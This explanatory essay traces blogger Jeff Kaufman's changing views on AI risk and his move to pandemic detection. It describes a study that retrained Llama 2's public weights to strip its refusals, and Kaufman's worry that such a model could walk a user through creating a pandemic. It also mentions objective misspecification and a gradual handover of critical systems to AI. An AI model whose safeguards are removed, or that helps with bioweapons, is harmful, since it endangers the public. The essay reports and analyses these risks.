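# Jeff Kaufman's views on AI risk, 2017 to 2026

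## The 2017 project: undecided on whether AI risk deserved priority

Jeff Kaufman is a software engineer and blogger, and an early participant in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Since 2022 he has worked on detecting pandemics. In June 2017 he began a series of blog posts on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), setting out to decide whether those risks deserved priority. By December 2026 the series included *Why I'm Scared About AI* (2026), which he also posted to the forum LessWrong under the username jefftk.

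Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than humans, and in 2017 Kaufman used the word for the source of the risk he was assessing. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Timelines are estimates of how soon AI of a given capability will arrive. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent collapse of civilization. In machine learning (ML), the approach behind nearly all current AI, a system learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

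In *Superintelligence Risk Project*, the conclusion he published in September 2017, Kaufman traced the worry about superintelligence to the difficulty of specifying what people care about. He used an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose a system optimizes a function of n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, they may hate the result. For example, if a designer rewards a delivery robot only for speed, the objective leaves out pedestrian safety. This did little harm in 2017, since engineers struggled to get AI systems to do anything at all, but Kaufman thought it could become a real problem as the systems grew more capable.

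### Reading, interviews and public notes

In the summer of 2017, Kaufman was between jobs and deciding what to work on. Many effective altruists wanted to make AI risk one of the highest priorities, while the mainstream view in ML was that nobody could do useful work on it, at least not yet. On June 26, in *Looking into AI Risk*, Kaufman (2017) proposed to spend a few days finding out why the two groups disagreed. He was close to both, could program, and had the time.

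If Kaufman still thought AI risk was a poor field to work in after the project, he could try to persuade others, which mattered because 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization within EA, was recommending the field to many people who could be doing something else. If he changed his mind, he could try to persuade his friends in ML and perhaps find a job close to his existing skills. The word "still" in the first option suggests that he began as a skeptic, so his eventual indecision was probably some movement toward giving AI risk priority.

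The project grew from a few days to about a month. Kaufman (2017) reported in *Superintelligence Risk Project*, the post that opened the larger effort, that by July 3 he had read nearly all the suggested material by word count, but only about two thirds of the pieces. The figures differ because Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is very long. His original reading list leaned heavily toward making AI risk a priority. Only one item, an essay by Maciej Ceglowski, opposed this, so Kaufman asked readers for skeptical pieces by ML experts. Interviews did more to balance his sources. He let each person choose between no write-up, an anonymous one and a named one, and they could change their minds even after he had drafted it. One interviewee did so after a long exchange of edits, and Kaufman published nothing from that conversation.

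The Substack copy of Kaufman's conclusion lists the project's posts by date, with eleven entries before the final one, four of them conversations. He had applied for an EA grant to support the work but withdrew after the phone interview. The project ended partly because the questions were hard. By the third week he felt he was hitting diminishing returns, and he also found that he did not much like the work, which was solitary and required a kind of thinking he enjoyed only in moderation. Job applications and house projects then delayed the write-up until September 15.

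### Three camps and a hypothesis that failed

In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update*, written a little over a week into the project, Kaufman (2017) sorted the people he had read and talked to into three camps. Much of the argument concerned *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Dario Amodei (later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic) and others. It sets out practical research questions about making ML systems behave as intended.

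- AGI is too far away for anyone to tell what it will be like, so nobody can make progress on its safety now. The *Concrete Problems* agenda is good ML research but has no extra value against superintelligence risk. Kaufman attributed this view to most ML researchers and a high fraction of people who apply ML in practice.
- AGI may arrive soon in the form of systems similar to current ones, or it may arrive later but lessons from current systems will carry over. Either way, researchers should improve the alignment, transparency and robustness of what they have. He found this view especially common among researchers working on AGI, and uncommon among practitioners.
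- Safe AGI requires a solid theory of what intelligence is and how a system should make decisions and handle uncertainty, so that its builders can prove it aligned. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit closely tied to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, championed this view, which was relatively popular within EA.

Kaufman thought that people who called safety work premature and people who wanted to do it on current systems disagreed mainly about whether AGI would resemble those systems. ML researchers disagreed with MIRI for a different reason. They doubted that theory could advance without constant testing in real systems, while MIRI's theorists doubted that anyone should trust a system based on observation alone, without proof. Kaufman also suspected a difference in temperament, because effective altruists seemed more comfortable backing work that had something like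 a 15% chance of success but would matter a great deal if it succeeded.

Kaufman had wondered whether ordinary commercial incentives might solve the problem, since companies want their AI systems to do what they intend. Talking to Amodei convinced him that this was the wrong question. Amodei said that research on transparency and safety has short-run benefits but larger long-run ones, so companies will tend to underinvest in it. The field also had more promising directions than researchers, so what got explored depended on individual taste.

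On July 11, in *Technical Distance to AGI*, Kaufman (2017) tried to reduce the dispute within ML to one quantity, the chance that systems much like those of 2017 would lead to AGI soon. He supposed that most of his interviewees would consider the *Concrete Problems* questions very important for safety if there were a 10% chance of that within ten years, but interesting and useful rather than altruistically important if the chance were below 1%. He had not yet asked any of them about this, but planned to write back to ask whether it captured their views and to get their probability estimates.

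A week later, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II*, Kaufman (2017) wrote that he had been wrong to think distance to AGI was the main thing separating ML researchers who believed in working on AI risk now from those who did not. He did not explain why, but recommended three readers' comments on the earlier post. He continued, however, to treat distance to AGI as central to how much safety work is worth.

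He had little faith in the forecasts available at the time. Expert surveys covered the timing of AGI, not whether it would look like existing systems, and his main impression was that respondents gave off-the-cuff answers. In the same July 18 update, he recorded a 1:9 bet with someone named Dave on whether there would be driverless cars in the next ten years.

The descriptions of catastrophe also bothered him. He had gathered the examples he could find of how people might lose control of an AI system, and he found them much less realistic than the equivalent stories about nuclear weapons or bioterrorism. He publicly asked for better ones, and Yudkowsky and Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, replied, as Dai (2017) noted in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk (by Jeff Kaufman)*. Whether someone can describe a vivid, plausible scenario is weak evidence of how large a risk is, particularly when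 the danger comes from a technology nobody has built. Still, the difference in realism helps explain why a programmer with no prior commitment would find biological or nuclear risk easier to believe in.

### The September conclusion

In his September summary, Kaufman said he was not convinced either that AI risk should be a high priority or that it shouldn't be. People in a good position to know had given him views ranging from "overwhelmingly likely to go badly" to "overwhelmingly likely to go well." He did not think this range of views helped much in deciding what to do, because many of the proposed measures make sense as long as disaster is likely enough to be worth preventing. He thought it mattered more whether any of the available work would help.

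Kaufman considered the theory-first program first, since it was the only technical approach he had heard of before the project. He relied on a summary of the case for it by Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had made a grant to MIRI. According to this argument, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems people will not be able to intervene once the system is capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment, so the fundamentals should be understood first. The argument does not depend on any particular failure, because deep understanding is supposed to protect even against failures nobody has thought of.

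ML researchers who knew of this program were mostly negative about it. Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University, told Kaufman that the AI risk community's deductions were consistent with one another but that nobody was testing them against the world. Littman argued that if nobody can tell whether such work is progress, it probably isn't. Kaufman largely agreed. He was "very skeptical" that theory could advance an engineering field except by consolidating what people already knew, mostly because of his experience with academic computer science papers. Neither Open Philanthropy's write-up of its grant nor Dewey's own assessment made him more hopeful.

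This objection is compatible with Dewey's premises. Small design errors in a powerful system could be fatal even if theorists working without such a system have no reliable way to find out what the errors are. In that case the premises would give a reason for alarm without making MIRI's remedy any more likely to work. Kaufman did not say this himself, but his position allows for it.

Kaufman had a more favorable view of safety work on existing systems. This work included training systems to learn their goals from human feedback, so that programmers don't have to write a formula for success, as well as tools that show how a neural network represents concepts and methods for explaining its decisions. He thought the value of this work depended on how many breakthroughs and how much better hardware the field still needed to reach human-level AI.

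If the distance is short, people will soon be relying on systems similar to current ones, so it is very important to understand those systems and be able to get them to do what people want.

If the distance is long, Kaufman found the case "more complex and somewhat weaker," but he offered three arguments for doing the work anyway. One was that early research might lay the groundwork for later research. But the same research gets easier as hardware improves and other parts of the field advance, and waiting lowers the risk of solving a problem that turns out not to matter. He was unsure which consideration was stronger, but leaned toward waiting after talking to researchers.

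He also saw value in building an AI safety research field. If safety one day became extremely important, it would help to already have trained researchers, a culture of doing the work well, and a sense that it was a respectable academic path. Maintaining a field before it is needed would normally take a lot of resources, but this one required only modest resources because making current systems safer is generally good ML research in its own right.

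His remaining argument was about preventing a split between ML and safety work. Several researchers he spoke to had such a low opinion of MIRI's work and Elon Musk's recent public comments that he feared ML researchers as a whole might come to see safety as something they didn't do. In July he had read Open Philanthropy's notes on how new fields grow, which discuss cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. He concluded from them that heavy publicity before any scientific success turns scientists in neighboring fields against a new field and deprives it of technical talent. He thought superintelligence risk was close to meeting the same fate, and that a healthy group of people who did good ML work and also took loss of control seriously would offer some protection.

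Of the three arguments, only the groundwork argument, which he leaned against, depends on 2017's results applying to AGI. The other two depend on who is in the field and what its members think of safety, so they hold even if every paper from 2017 proves useless. Kaufman could therefore doubt the lasting value of the research and still want people to do it. He also mentioned, without weighing it, that forecasting is hard and there may be little warning between systems that are clearly not very capable and systems that are extremely capable. On that view, it is always worth having some people working on the problem.

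Kaufman based his conclusion on AGI being "still pretty far" off, in both time and technical work. He thought safety research would be moderately more efficient later, and that existing researchers would also find it more compelling then. Most of its present value was in field building. He therefore favored slow, consistent growth, with the people best suited to the work going into it, though he had trouble saying how many that should be.

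Kaufman acknowledged that highly qualified researchers held "massively different views" on how capable ML systems were, how capable they would soon become, and how anyone could influence their development. He believed better answers were within reach, but that finding them would take much deeper knowledge of ML than he had. His estimate that AGI was far off answers one of these disputed questions, so it is best read as a leaning. He attached no date or probability to it, and the 10% and 1% figures from July were thresholds at which he expected other people's priorities to change. If he had thought AGI was close, however, his own analysis would have made safety work on current systems very important. His uncertainty about how far off AGI was therefore left him undecided on whether AI risk deserved priority.

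Kaufman was much surer about automation. He wrote that existing technology was already more than sufficient to automate an enormous range of tasks. In a footnote, he added that even if computers stopped getting faster and researchers had no new theoretical insights, the world would still be positioned for "massive technological unemployment." That expectation did not depend on AGI, and he raised job losses again in later forecasts. After the September post, he filed nothing under his blog's AI-risk tag until November 2024.

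## The 2022 move to pandemic detection

Kaufman returned to Google in early September 2017, about ten days before he published his conclusion on AI risk. He went back to earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. He left again on June 10, 2022. Two years earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. ChatGPT came out less than six months after he left.

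He went to work for the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), a pandemic-detection project since renamed SecureBio Detection, which he now leads. The plan in 2022 was to collect wastewater and sequence the DNA and RNA in it to catch future pandemics earlier.

### Reasons for leaving Google

In *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory*, Kaufman (2022) gave three reasons for the move. EA had much more funding than before, so earning to give mattered less. The lack of good feedback loops had long put him off existential-risk work, but some areas now had them. He had also found an in-person role in Boston where he could apply his skills to one of those areas.

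In comments on his October 2023 career review, *My Mid-Career Transition into Biosecurity*, Kaufman (2023) explained that since about 2016 he had thought he could do more good by working directly on a problem than by donating, but he couldn't find a project that suited him. His biggest motivation was the belief that organizations would probably rather have his time than his money. In 2013, by contrast, he had seen many important things that people could do if they had the funds.

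By the time of the review, EA funding was scarcer again, and he wrote that earning to give had become more valuable than when he left. He still thought his own work was worth more than his donations had been, but he no longer expected that to be true for everyone. He advised people in his old position to apply for a job and ask the organization whether it would prefer their work or their donations.

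The decision took about ten weeks. Kaufman began thinking about more direct work after a conversation with EA friends in late March 2022. One of them, who worked at 80,000 Hours, later suggested by email that biology might offer impact, in-person colleagues and a job in Boston. In May he talked to three groups he was seriously considering: the NAO, the vaccine company Alvea, and SecureDNA, which works on screening synthetic DNA orders. He gave notice at Google on May 24, eleven days before he settled on the NAO. By then he was choosing among biosecurity organizations, and his published timeline of the decision lists no AI organization.

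### What he meant by feedback loops

A feedback loop here is a way to learn from results whether work is going well, early enough to correct it. A programmer trying to speed up a web page can measure its loading time the same day. People trying to prevent human extinction can't check their work against the outcome, since extinction would happen at most once and nobody could learn from it afterward. They have to judge their progress by something else they can observe.

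Kaufman wrote that his main doubt about existential risk work had long been its lack of ways to check progress. By 2022 he thought people in several major areas could tell whether they were making progress and executing well. He was especially enthusiastic about concrete projects to prevent or limit catastrophic pandemics. A detection team, for example, can find out whether its software picks up viruses that are already circulating.

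A good result on a test like that would not prove that the system could catch an engineered pandemic, one caused by a deliberately created or altered pathogen. In October 2023 the NAO did not yet have a system that could flag anything. Kaufman acknowledged that in one sense his impact so far had been zero, though he thought his expected impact was much larger than it would have been at Google. He wanted feedback on progress and execution, but he was still relying on judgment about whether those would help avert a pandemic.

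Kaufman had applied much the same standard in 2017, when he objected to MIRI's untested theory, and in 2022 he extended the objection to existential-risk work in general. The standard doesn't exclude AI safety, however, because researchers can run experiments on existing AI systems. He did not list the "several major areas" he had in mind in 2022, so they may well have included some AI research.

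### What the job change implies about AI

Kaufman did not mention AI in the announcement, though he later described the move as a response to a danger from AI. The reasons he gave were about where he could make progress and what suited him. They are consistent with thinking AI either more or less dangerous than pandemics, so his choice of job is not evidence that he ranked biological risk higher.

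On October 3, 2023, a reader of the career review asked Kaufman why he had not gone into AI risk, which seemed a more natural step for a programmer. Kaufman answered that some areas of biology, including his, are also very computational. He strongly valued working in person and living in Boston, and biology seemed better for both. He had also thought EA was "overinvesting in AI relative to bio." Two days later, another reader asked whether he still believed this. He replied that it was probably still true, but he hadn't thought about it much because none of his decisions depended on it.

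That last reason compares how much EA was putting into each field. If AI work already has many people and biosecurity has few, one more person may achieve more in biosecurity even if AI is the greater threat. Kaufman did not say in these comments which threat he thought was greater.

In *Jeff Kaufman* (2026), a video interview for an EA website, he recalled that he had already considered working on pandemics in 2017. He had become reasonably convinced that people were vulnerable, because infections spread through the air and biology was getting easier to engineer. But after talking to some people, he concluded that a software engineer couldn't do much about it. In 2022 the contact at 80,000 Hours told him this had changed, and several projects could now use someone with his background. The work turned out to resemble his old job in some ways, since it involved handling very large amounts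 of data efficiently and turning a researcher's vague idea of what to look for into a program.

This is a recollection from nine years later, but the older record supports it. In 2017 Kaufman found stories about bioterrorism much more realistic than stories about people losing control of AI, and his 2022 timeline includes the same contact at 80,000 Hours. So he was probably already worried about pandemics in 2017 and had found a way to be useful by 2022. In April 2025 Kaufman added a reason for choosing the NAO in particular. He had thought it had good people and an important problem but was too academic, with too little experience building things and moving quickly.

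### Reactions to language models, 2022 and 2023

Kaufman filed nothing under his AI-risk tag for seven years, during which OpenAI released GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. He wrote about language models under other tags, so the gap reflects how he filed his posts rather than a lack of views. But those posts date from after the job change, and they do not show what he thought of GPT-3 when it appeared in 2020.

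On December 3, 2022, a few days after ChatGPT's release, Kaufman published *Can GPT-3 Write Contra Dances?* Contra is a folk dance for couples in two long lines, and its choreographers fit a sequence of standard figures to the music. He chose it because it has several levels of constraint that should be increasingly hard for a model. Over six conversations, ChatGPT used real figures almost every time and always divided the dance into four parts of sixteen beats. But it gave nearly every figure eight beats, including those that take longer, and when its dances did move dancers on to new neighbors with their partners, he thought this was by chance. None of the dances would have been satisfying to dance. He noticed that ChatGPT could sometimes state a rule correctly and then fail to apply it. He was curious how later versions would do, but the post did not discuss risk.

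He sounded much more worried in *Public Weights?*, a post of November 1, 2023 about a preprint by colleagues at SecureBio, the nonprofit that houses the NAO. Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 model (the numbers that determine its behavior), and his colleagues cheaply retrained the model so that it no longer refused dangerous requests. They then ran a one-hour hackathon to see whether people could use the altered model to learn how to obtain a past pandemic virus.

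Kaufman thought the paper mixed two claims. The first was that publishing a model's weights lets anyone remove its safeguards, which he thought the paper showed pretty well. The second was that models of the time already gave real help to someone trying to start a pandemic. The hackathon could not settle the second claim because it had no control group working without an LLM. Kaufman guessed that a control group would do quite a bit worse, but noted that a prediction market put the chance of this at only 17%. Whatever the answer for 2023, he thought it pretty likely that public models would make such an attack significantly easier within a few years.

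Kaufman thought it would be a massive loss if people could use LLMs only through a few cautious, highly regulated organizations, but he saw no other way to avoid widespread destruction unless someone found safeguards that users couldn't trivially remove. In a comment the next day, he hoped that developers would not publish even the next round of models, or at least not without thorough evaluations. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in a private model, it can restrict or modify the model, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

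At the end of the post he compared his view with the one he had held in 2017, when he had asked for examples of risk from AI and hadn't much liked any of them. Now he found it "pretty plausible" that someone would ask an LLM how to kill everyone and that it would walk them through creating a pandemic. He announced this change himself, a year before he next used the AI-risk tag. But the system in this example does what its user wants, while the examples he had asked for in 2017 were about people losing control of an AI system. He did not say that he now found those any more convincing.

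### Why past attacks may be a poor guide

A month later Kaufman set out why he thought engineered pandemics were such a large risk. The title of *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023) borrows a term from machine learning for cases unlike the data a system has learned from. He began with the obvious way to estimate the risk, which is to count the deaths in past attacks by individuals and small groups:

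| Event | Deaths, as Kaufman gave them |
|---|---|
| 2001 anthrax attacks, the deadliest biological attack by a small group | 5 |
| September 11 attacks, the deadliest attack of any kind by a small group | about 3,000 |
| Dam failure after Typhoon Nina, 1975 | 25,000 to 250,000 |
| Black Death | 75 million to 200 million |

On these figures, biological attacks look like a minor problem. The worst such attack so far had killed five people, and Kaufman admitted that it was a strong claim to say the world was heading for a future in which a small group could kill everyone.

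He argued that technology would change who attempts an attack. The historical record consists largely of attacks by terrorists, who use violence as a political tool. But a few people believe the world would be better without humans, perhaps because they care above all about nature or about ending suffering. They have no reason to carry out a small attack, which would cause misery without advancing their goal, so they are missing from the record and would remain so until a small group could kill nearly everyone. Kaufman expected that to become possible as causing a catastrophic pandemic required less knowledge, talent and resources. He thought some of these people would be capable and careful enough to work in secret for years.

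Kaufman's argument includes AI but doesn't depend on it. His main example of falling barriers was a future open model, stripped of its safeguards, that could guide a user through the whole process. But he added that even without LLMs, the number of graduate students capable of it was growing quickly. Two of the six countermeasures he listed concerned LLMs: making sure they don't help people kill everyone, and checking that companies release open models only with safeguards that users can't easily remove. The others were screening by companies that sell biological services, better protective equipment, faster evaluation of vaccines and medicines, and his own work on detecting stealth pandemics, which infect many people before symptoms reveal them.

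If Kaufman is right about who is missing from the record, a low death toll in the past does not show that the future risk is low. The risk may not be high either, and he gave no probability. It depends on whether a small group could ever do what he described. A commenter on LessWrong objected that he had not shown that a pathogen able to kill everyone could exist, that anyone could design one without large-scale experiments, or that a small group could produce and spread it with modest resources. The commenter also thought his focus on lone fanatics would misdirect effort, because large institutions were far more likely to kill millions. Governments already have the expertise, the commenter argued, so keeping information out of LLMs would do little to stop them.

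Kaufman replied that he was not trying to prove feasibility in the post, because the full case was hard to make in public without helping an attacker. He relied instead on Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who, he said, thought such a pathogen could be designed. He also said that his countermeasures would be worth taking against a pandemic that killed 5% of people.

Kaufman had defended this kind of secrecy in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (August 2023). When someone publishes a software flaw, the company responsible can fix it and users can protect themselves, but biology has no such company, and a fix can take years. He regretted that people could not openly discuss what worried them most and so had a harder time deciding which problems deserved priority. Anyone weighing biological risk against AI risk faces that difficulty, because part of the biological case has to be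 taken on trust. This reliance on trust is also hard to reconcile with the standard Kaufman applied to MIRI. He could point to measurable progress in detecting pandemics, but outsiders could not test his reasons for thinking the threat so large.

The commenter gave some weight to Esvelt's opinion but doubted that the task was as easy as an expert might expect, and asked how other people with similar qualifications reacted to Esvelt's view. Kaufman didn't know, but guessed that they were generally much less concerned, mainly because they had spent their careers on natural risks and not on what a person might do deliberately. He accepted that readers should end up much more skeptical than he was if they distrust experts who won't share their full reasons, or if they trust different experts.

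## November 2024: expecting serious changes within two to five years

By late 2024 Kaufman was using LLMs every day in his work on pathogen detection. For many tasks they were faster than he was, more capable, or both, and he saw no sign of their progress slowing. Kaufman (2024) wrote in *Personal AI Planning* that if this progress continued, the effects on society would start to accelerate as the models overtook more and more people. "I think we could see serious changes in the next 2-5 years," he wrote on November 10.

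That window runs from November 2026 to November 2029. Kaufman's forecast is about changes to society, but he did not say which changes would count as serious. He gave no date for AGI and no probability of a catastrophe. He made the forecast conditional on continued progress, and the word "could" means that a lack of serious changes by November 2029 would not strictly prove him wrong.

Kaufman relied mainly on researchers' conflicting opinions in 2017, but in 2024 he drew on what he had seen LLMs do in his own job. He was well placed to judge that, but programming may suit LLMs unusually well, so his experience is weaker evidence of how soon they will overtake people in other kinds of work.

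Kaufman does not mention in the post his 2017 judgment that AGI was still pretty far off, or say that he had changed his mind. The two views are compatible, since AI could change society a great deal without reaching AGI. But he expected AI to outdo a growing share of people, with serious effects possible within five years, so he probably no longer thought AGI was very distant.

### Why he still saved for retirement

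Kaufman took the forecast seriously at work but mostly ignored it in his personal life. He had used past returns and utility prices to decide to buy more solar panels but not a heat pump. He booked dance gigs a year or more ahead, saved for retirement, and was preparing his children for a world like the recent past.

He admitted that this looked odd for someone who expected a different future. He argued that most scenarios with extremely capable AI turn out either very good or very bad, and that if everyone ends up rich or dead, how wisely he saved, invested or parented will make little difference. His private decisions matter most if AI turns out to be less important, perhaps only as transformative as the internet, so he thought it reasonable to plan for that.

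An invented example shows how the argument works and what it leaves out. Someone has $10,000 and can either spend it on a long trip this year or put it into a retirement account. The figures for how much good each choice does that person are in arbitrary units.

| Outcome | Trip this year | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes everyone rich | 10 | 0 |
| AI kills everyone before this person retires | 10 | 0 |
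| AI matters about as much as the internet | 10 | 30 |

Saving helps only in the last row. Kaufman's point is that someone working out how much they will need in old age should therefore picture that outcome and ignore the other two. But the trip is worth 10 in every row. If p is the probability of the last outcome, saving is worth 30p on average, which is more than the trip only if p is above one third. Saving is worth 15 if p is 50%, but only 6 if p is 20%. So the more likely someone thinks it is that AI will make everyone rich or dead, the weaker the case for giving up anything now.

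When two options cost the same today, such as two retirement funds, a person should pick the one that does better in an ordinary future, however unlikely that future is. One commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Personal AI Planning* had faced a somewhat similar choice when buying a ceiling fan. The salesperson warned that the fan's light would last only 10,000 hours and that the maker no longer produced replacements. At four hours a day that is almost seven years, and the commenter wasn't worried, because technology would have moved on so far by then. But Kaufman's reasoning implies that a buyer choosing between equally priced fans should assume life will still be ordinary in seven years, because the light matters only if it is.

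Saving for retirement means giving something up now, so it also makes sense only if there is a decent chance that AI will matter less. Kaufman put no number on that chance. Some people with short timelines have compromised. In an EA Forum thread, *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person whose timeline had shortened by about twenty years in a few months was still saving for retirement, but also spending more freely and moving into a career in AI.

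### Exceptions and an objection

Kaufman listed five areas where it might be worth acting differently, and three of them involve giving something up now for a later benefit that AI could make irrelevant. He had become a bit more willing to put up with problems in his wrists and other joints, since he no longer assumed that medicine would stay on its recent path. A treatment that causes discomfort now and helps only years later is less attractive if a better one may be coming. He thought it plausible that installing solar panels had been a mistake, because even with a good return they tied up money he might want to move. He suggested that people deciding whether to have a child might ask how much of their wish depends on the distant future, such as the prospect of grandchildren. They might then want to have the child earlier than planned, or to wait, since a child conceived a few years later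 might benefit from embryo selection or genome editing.

The other two areas were careers and investments. If his children had been a bit older, Kaufman would have wanted to advise them on how quickly AI might change the fields they liked and what regulation might slow that change. He also suspected that markets were underpricing AI, except in the most direct investments, such as the chipmaker Nvidia. He had not acted on this because it is hard to predict which companies will gain or lose in ways that prices don't already reflect.

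Advice of this kind is most useful if AI upends the economy but people still need jobs and still own shares, a future that the division into rich, dead and ordinary does not cover. The massive technological unemployment that Kaufman wrote about in 2017 would be one such future, and the serious changes he now thought possible by 2029 could be another. Savings and a well-chosen career might matter a great deal during those years, even if everyone later ended up rich or dead.

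Another commenter on the EA Forum objected to the assumption that private choices stop mattering if AI goes well. The commenter argued that a person would have to be alive when the key medical advances arrived and be able to afford them. The commenter also imagined mind uploading and a scramble for resources, with the admittedly silly example of somebody auctioning off whole solar systems. Someone's health, money and power at one crucial moment could then affect whether they live for the next million years.

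In the invented example, this objection replaces the zero in the first row. If there is a 1% chance that the savings would buy something worth 10,000 units, saving is worth 100 in that outcome, ten times as much as the trip. But that result depends entirely on two made-up figures, and an ordinary retirement account would not buy much if solar systems were auctioned. The medical version is more plausible, since new treatments are often expensive at first. It gives people a reason to save and stay healthy, so it supports Kaufman's retirement saving for a reason he had set aside. The commenter admitted not following this advice, partly because they thought AI progress would probably stall before such breakthroughs, but thought even a small chance could be worth planning for.

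### A change of priorities at work

Kaufman applied the rich-or-dead argument only to his life outside work. At the NAO, he thought his choices could affect the outcome, so he planned for powerful AI. He described his approach in an internal strategy note, also written in November 2024. After light editing, he published it on April 19, 2025, as *AI Advances and Detection Strategy* (Kaufman, 2025).

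In the note he wrote that very large advances in AI were possible over the next few years, as LLMs got closer to significantly speeding up their own development. He had previously thought AI affected the NAO mainly by helping potential attackers, so shorter timelines just meant the team had to build a comprehensive detection system quickly. He now thought the team should also change which work it did first, because AI would probably speed up some parts of the job much more than others.

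A second invented example shows why the order matters. A team has 12 months of data analysis and 12 months of negotiations with sewage treatment plants to do, and it can do only one at a time. Without AI, the work takes 24 months in either order. If the team gets AI after a year that can do all the analysis in one month, the work still takes 24 months in total when the analysis came first, but only 13 when the negotiations did.

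To find the NAO's equivalent of the negotiations, Kaufman imagined the project with a far larger staff and asked what would then hold it up. Each senior person would have AI support equal to all the smart junior people they could effectively manage. He also mentioned AI systems as capable as experienced researchers, but his argument did not depend on them. If the team found itself in that position in a year or two, he thought it would have these regrets:

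- It would wish it had collected much more data, because a large virtual staff could learn far more from the data than the existing team could.
- It would wish it had started collecting on a large scale sooner. AI might make sequencing cheaper, but it could not supply data from years when nobody had taken samples.
- It would wish it had many more partnerships with organizations that provide samples and data, because people need time to build these.

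Old data is useful partly because one way to spot a new pathogen is to look for genetic sequences that are becoming more common, which requires a record of earlier weeks.

The falling price of sequencing is a reason to wait. In April 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) put the cost at under $1,000 per billion read pairs, an eighth of its estimate from two years before. (A read pair is the sequence from the two ends of one fragment of genetic material.) A lab could freeze samples now and sequence them when prices have fallen further, and the NAO had kept several hundred extracts from aircraft and city wastewater. Freezing would preserve the historical record cheaply. But until the samples are sequenced, nobody can use them to detect an outbreak, and programmers can't use their data to improve detection software. Expected lower prices therefore weaken the case for sequencing everything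 immediately, but not for taking samples early or finding partners.

Kaufman had reasoned similarly in 2017 about postponing some AI safety research. In the 2024 note, he used the idea to decide the order of the NAO's work. He did not discuss whether AI risk deserved priority over other problems, so his announced change of mind does not retract his 2017 conclusion. His new expectations seem to strengthen his earlier case for safety work on current systems, but he did not discuss this in either text.

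### The larger pilot

When he published the note in April 2025, Kaufman added that since drafting it the team had begun "an ambitious effort to scale up our pilot system." Open Philanthropy funded the effort with about $3 million over one year for sequencing wastewater. The project aimed for three runs a week on a large sequencing machine, each yielding roughly 25 billion read pairs. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System* estimates that this would typically be enough to flag a virus that people shed as they do influenza A before it had infected about 2% of people in the monitored areas.

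In the first three months of 2025, the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) sequenced 270 billion read pairs from thirteen sewersheds (areas that each drain to a single treatment plant), more than in all its earlier work combined. Its *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) reported 487 billion for the next three months, which works out to about 37 billion a week, half the target rate.

The number of sampling sites grew too. In November 2025 SecureBio (2025) counted 31 sites in 19 cities. Lungfish (2026), a partner group, had gone from weekly testing in one Missouri city in 2024 to 30 sites. The NAO also had a smaller program that collected nasal swabs from people in Boston. In January 2025 the team had not yet decided whether to expand the program or end it (Nucleic Acid Observatory, *NAO updates, January 2025*, 2025). It chose to expand after swabbing 728 people that winter, and by March 2026 it had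 collected more than 16,000 swabs.

This growth matches the priorities in Kaufman's note, but he did not say that the note caused it. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO updates, fall 2024* (2024) mentioned that the team had already secured more lab space to prepare for scaling up. When the NAO announced the expansion, it emphasized the danger of stealth pandemics and the lower price of sequencing. Kaufman did not become the project's sole leader until mid-2025, so the decision to expand was probably not his alone. In *Transcript*, an edited talk about how the project developed, Kaufman (2026) warned that his account would sound too neat, because key decisions had followed from mistakes, personality conflicts and luck. The pilot would probably have grown in some form without the note.

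For a while, the team had more data than it could fully analyze. By July 2025 its software for spotting signs of genetic engineering had processed 892 billion read pairs and flagged 413 groups of overlapping reads for people to check. Most were false alarms. Another 43 came from genomes that the software correctly flagged but that posed no danger to people, mostly contamination from other lab work. The team was also testing a method that looks for any sequence becoming more common, whether or not it resembles a known virus. Data from a single city produced too many candidates, and the team turned to approaches it could get working sooner.

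As the volume of data rose, human reviewers were at risk of having more flagged reads than they could handle. SecureBio (2026) reported in March that leading AI models now did the first review and settled the clear-cut cases, which had cut the work left for people by about 80%. This is only one task, but it is the kind of computational work that Kaufman had expected AI to speed up. Field samplers still collected the swabs in person, going out in Boston on most days.

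## What he fears most from AI, and how biological risk compares

In *Conflicted on AI Politics* (June 10, 2025), Kaufman set out which dangers from AI worried him most. About twice as many Americans expected AI to have a negative effect as a positive one, and he broadly agreed with the larger group. He wrote that computers were becoming smart in ways similar to people, and that they were also faster and cheaper.

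He named three dangers from AI and called them some of the most important problems in the world. AI could remove the technical barriers that keep ordinary people from creating pandemics. It could make surveillance and control easier for totalitarian regimes to maintain, because these regimes have always had to rely on people, who are inefficient and sometimes have moral objections. And people could gradually put AI in control of critical systems without effective safeguards to keep it aligned with human interests.

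With pandemics and surveillance, the AI does what its user wants, and the danger comes from the user. Only the handover of critical systems is a problem of alignment, the main subject of his 2017 project. At the time he did not find stories about losing control of AI very realistic. By June 2025 loss of control was one of his main worries, so he had probably come to see it as more realistic, though he did not present this as a change. A gradual handover may also be more believable than a sudden takeover, since people give up control themselves.

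### Objections he rejected and objections he shared

Kaufman described himself as temperamentally and culturally on the side of better technology and building things. When people opposed the rapid deployment of AI, he often thought their reasons were minor compared with the potential benefits. He found four common objections unconvincing:

- Energy and water: critics often massively overstate how much AI uses, and people can build solar power and desalination plants.
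- Reliability: critics compare AI's typical judgment with human judgment at its best, although people often perform well below their best.
- Art: technological progress has led to more artists than ever, and he expected people to spend more hours on art as the barriers fall.
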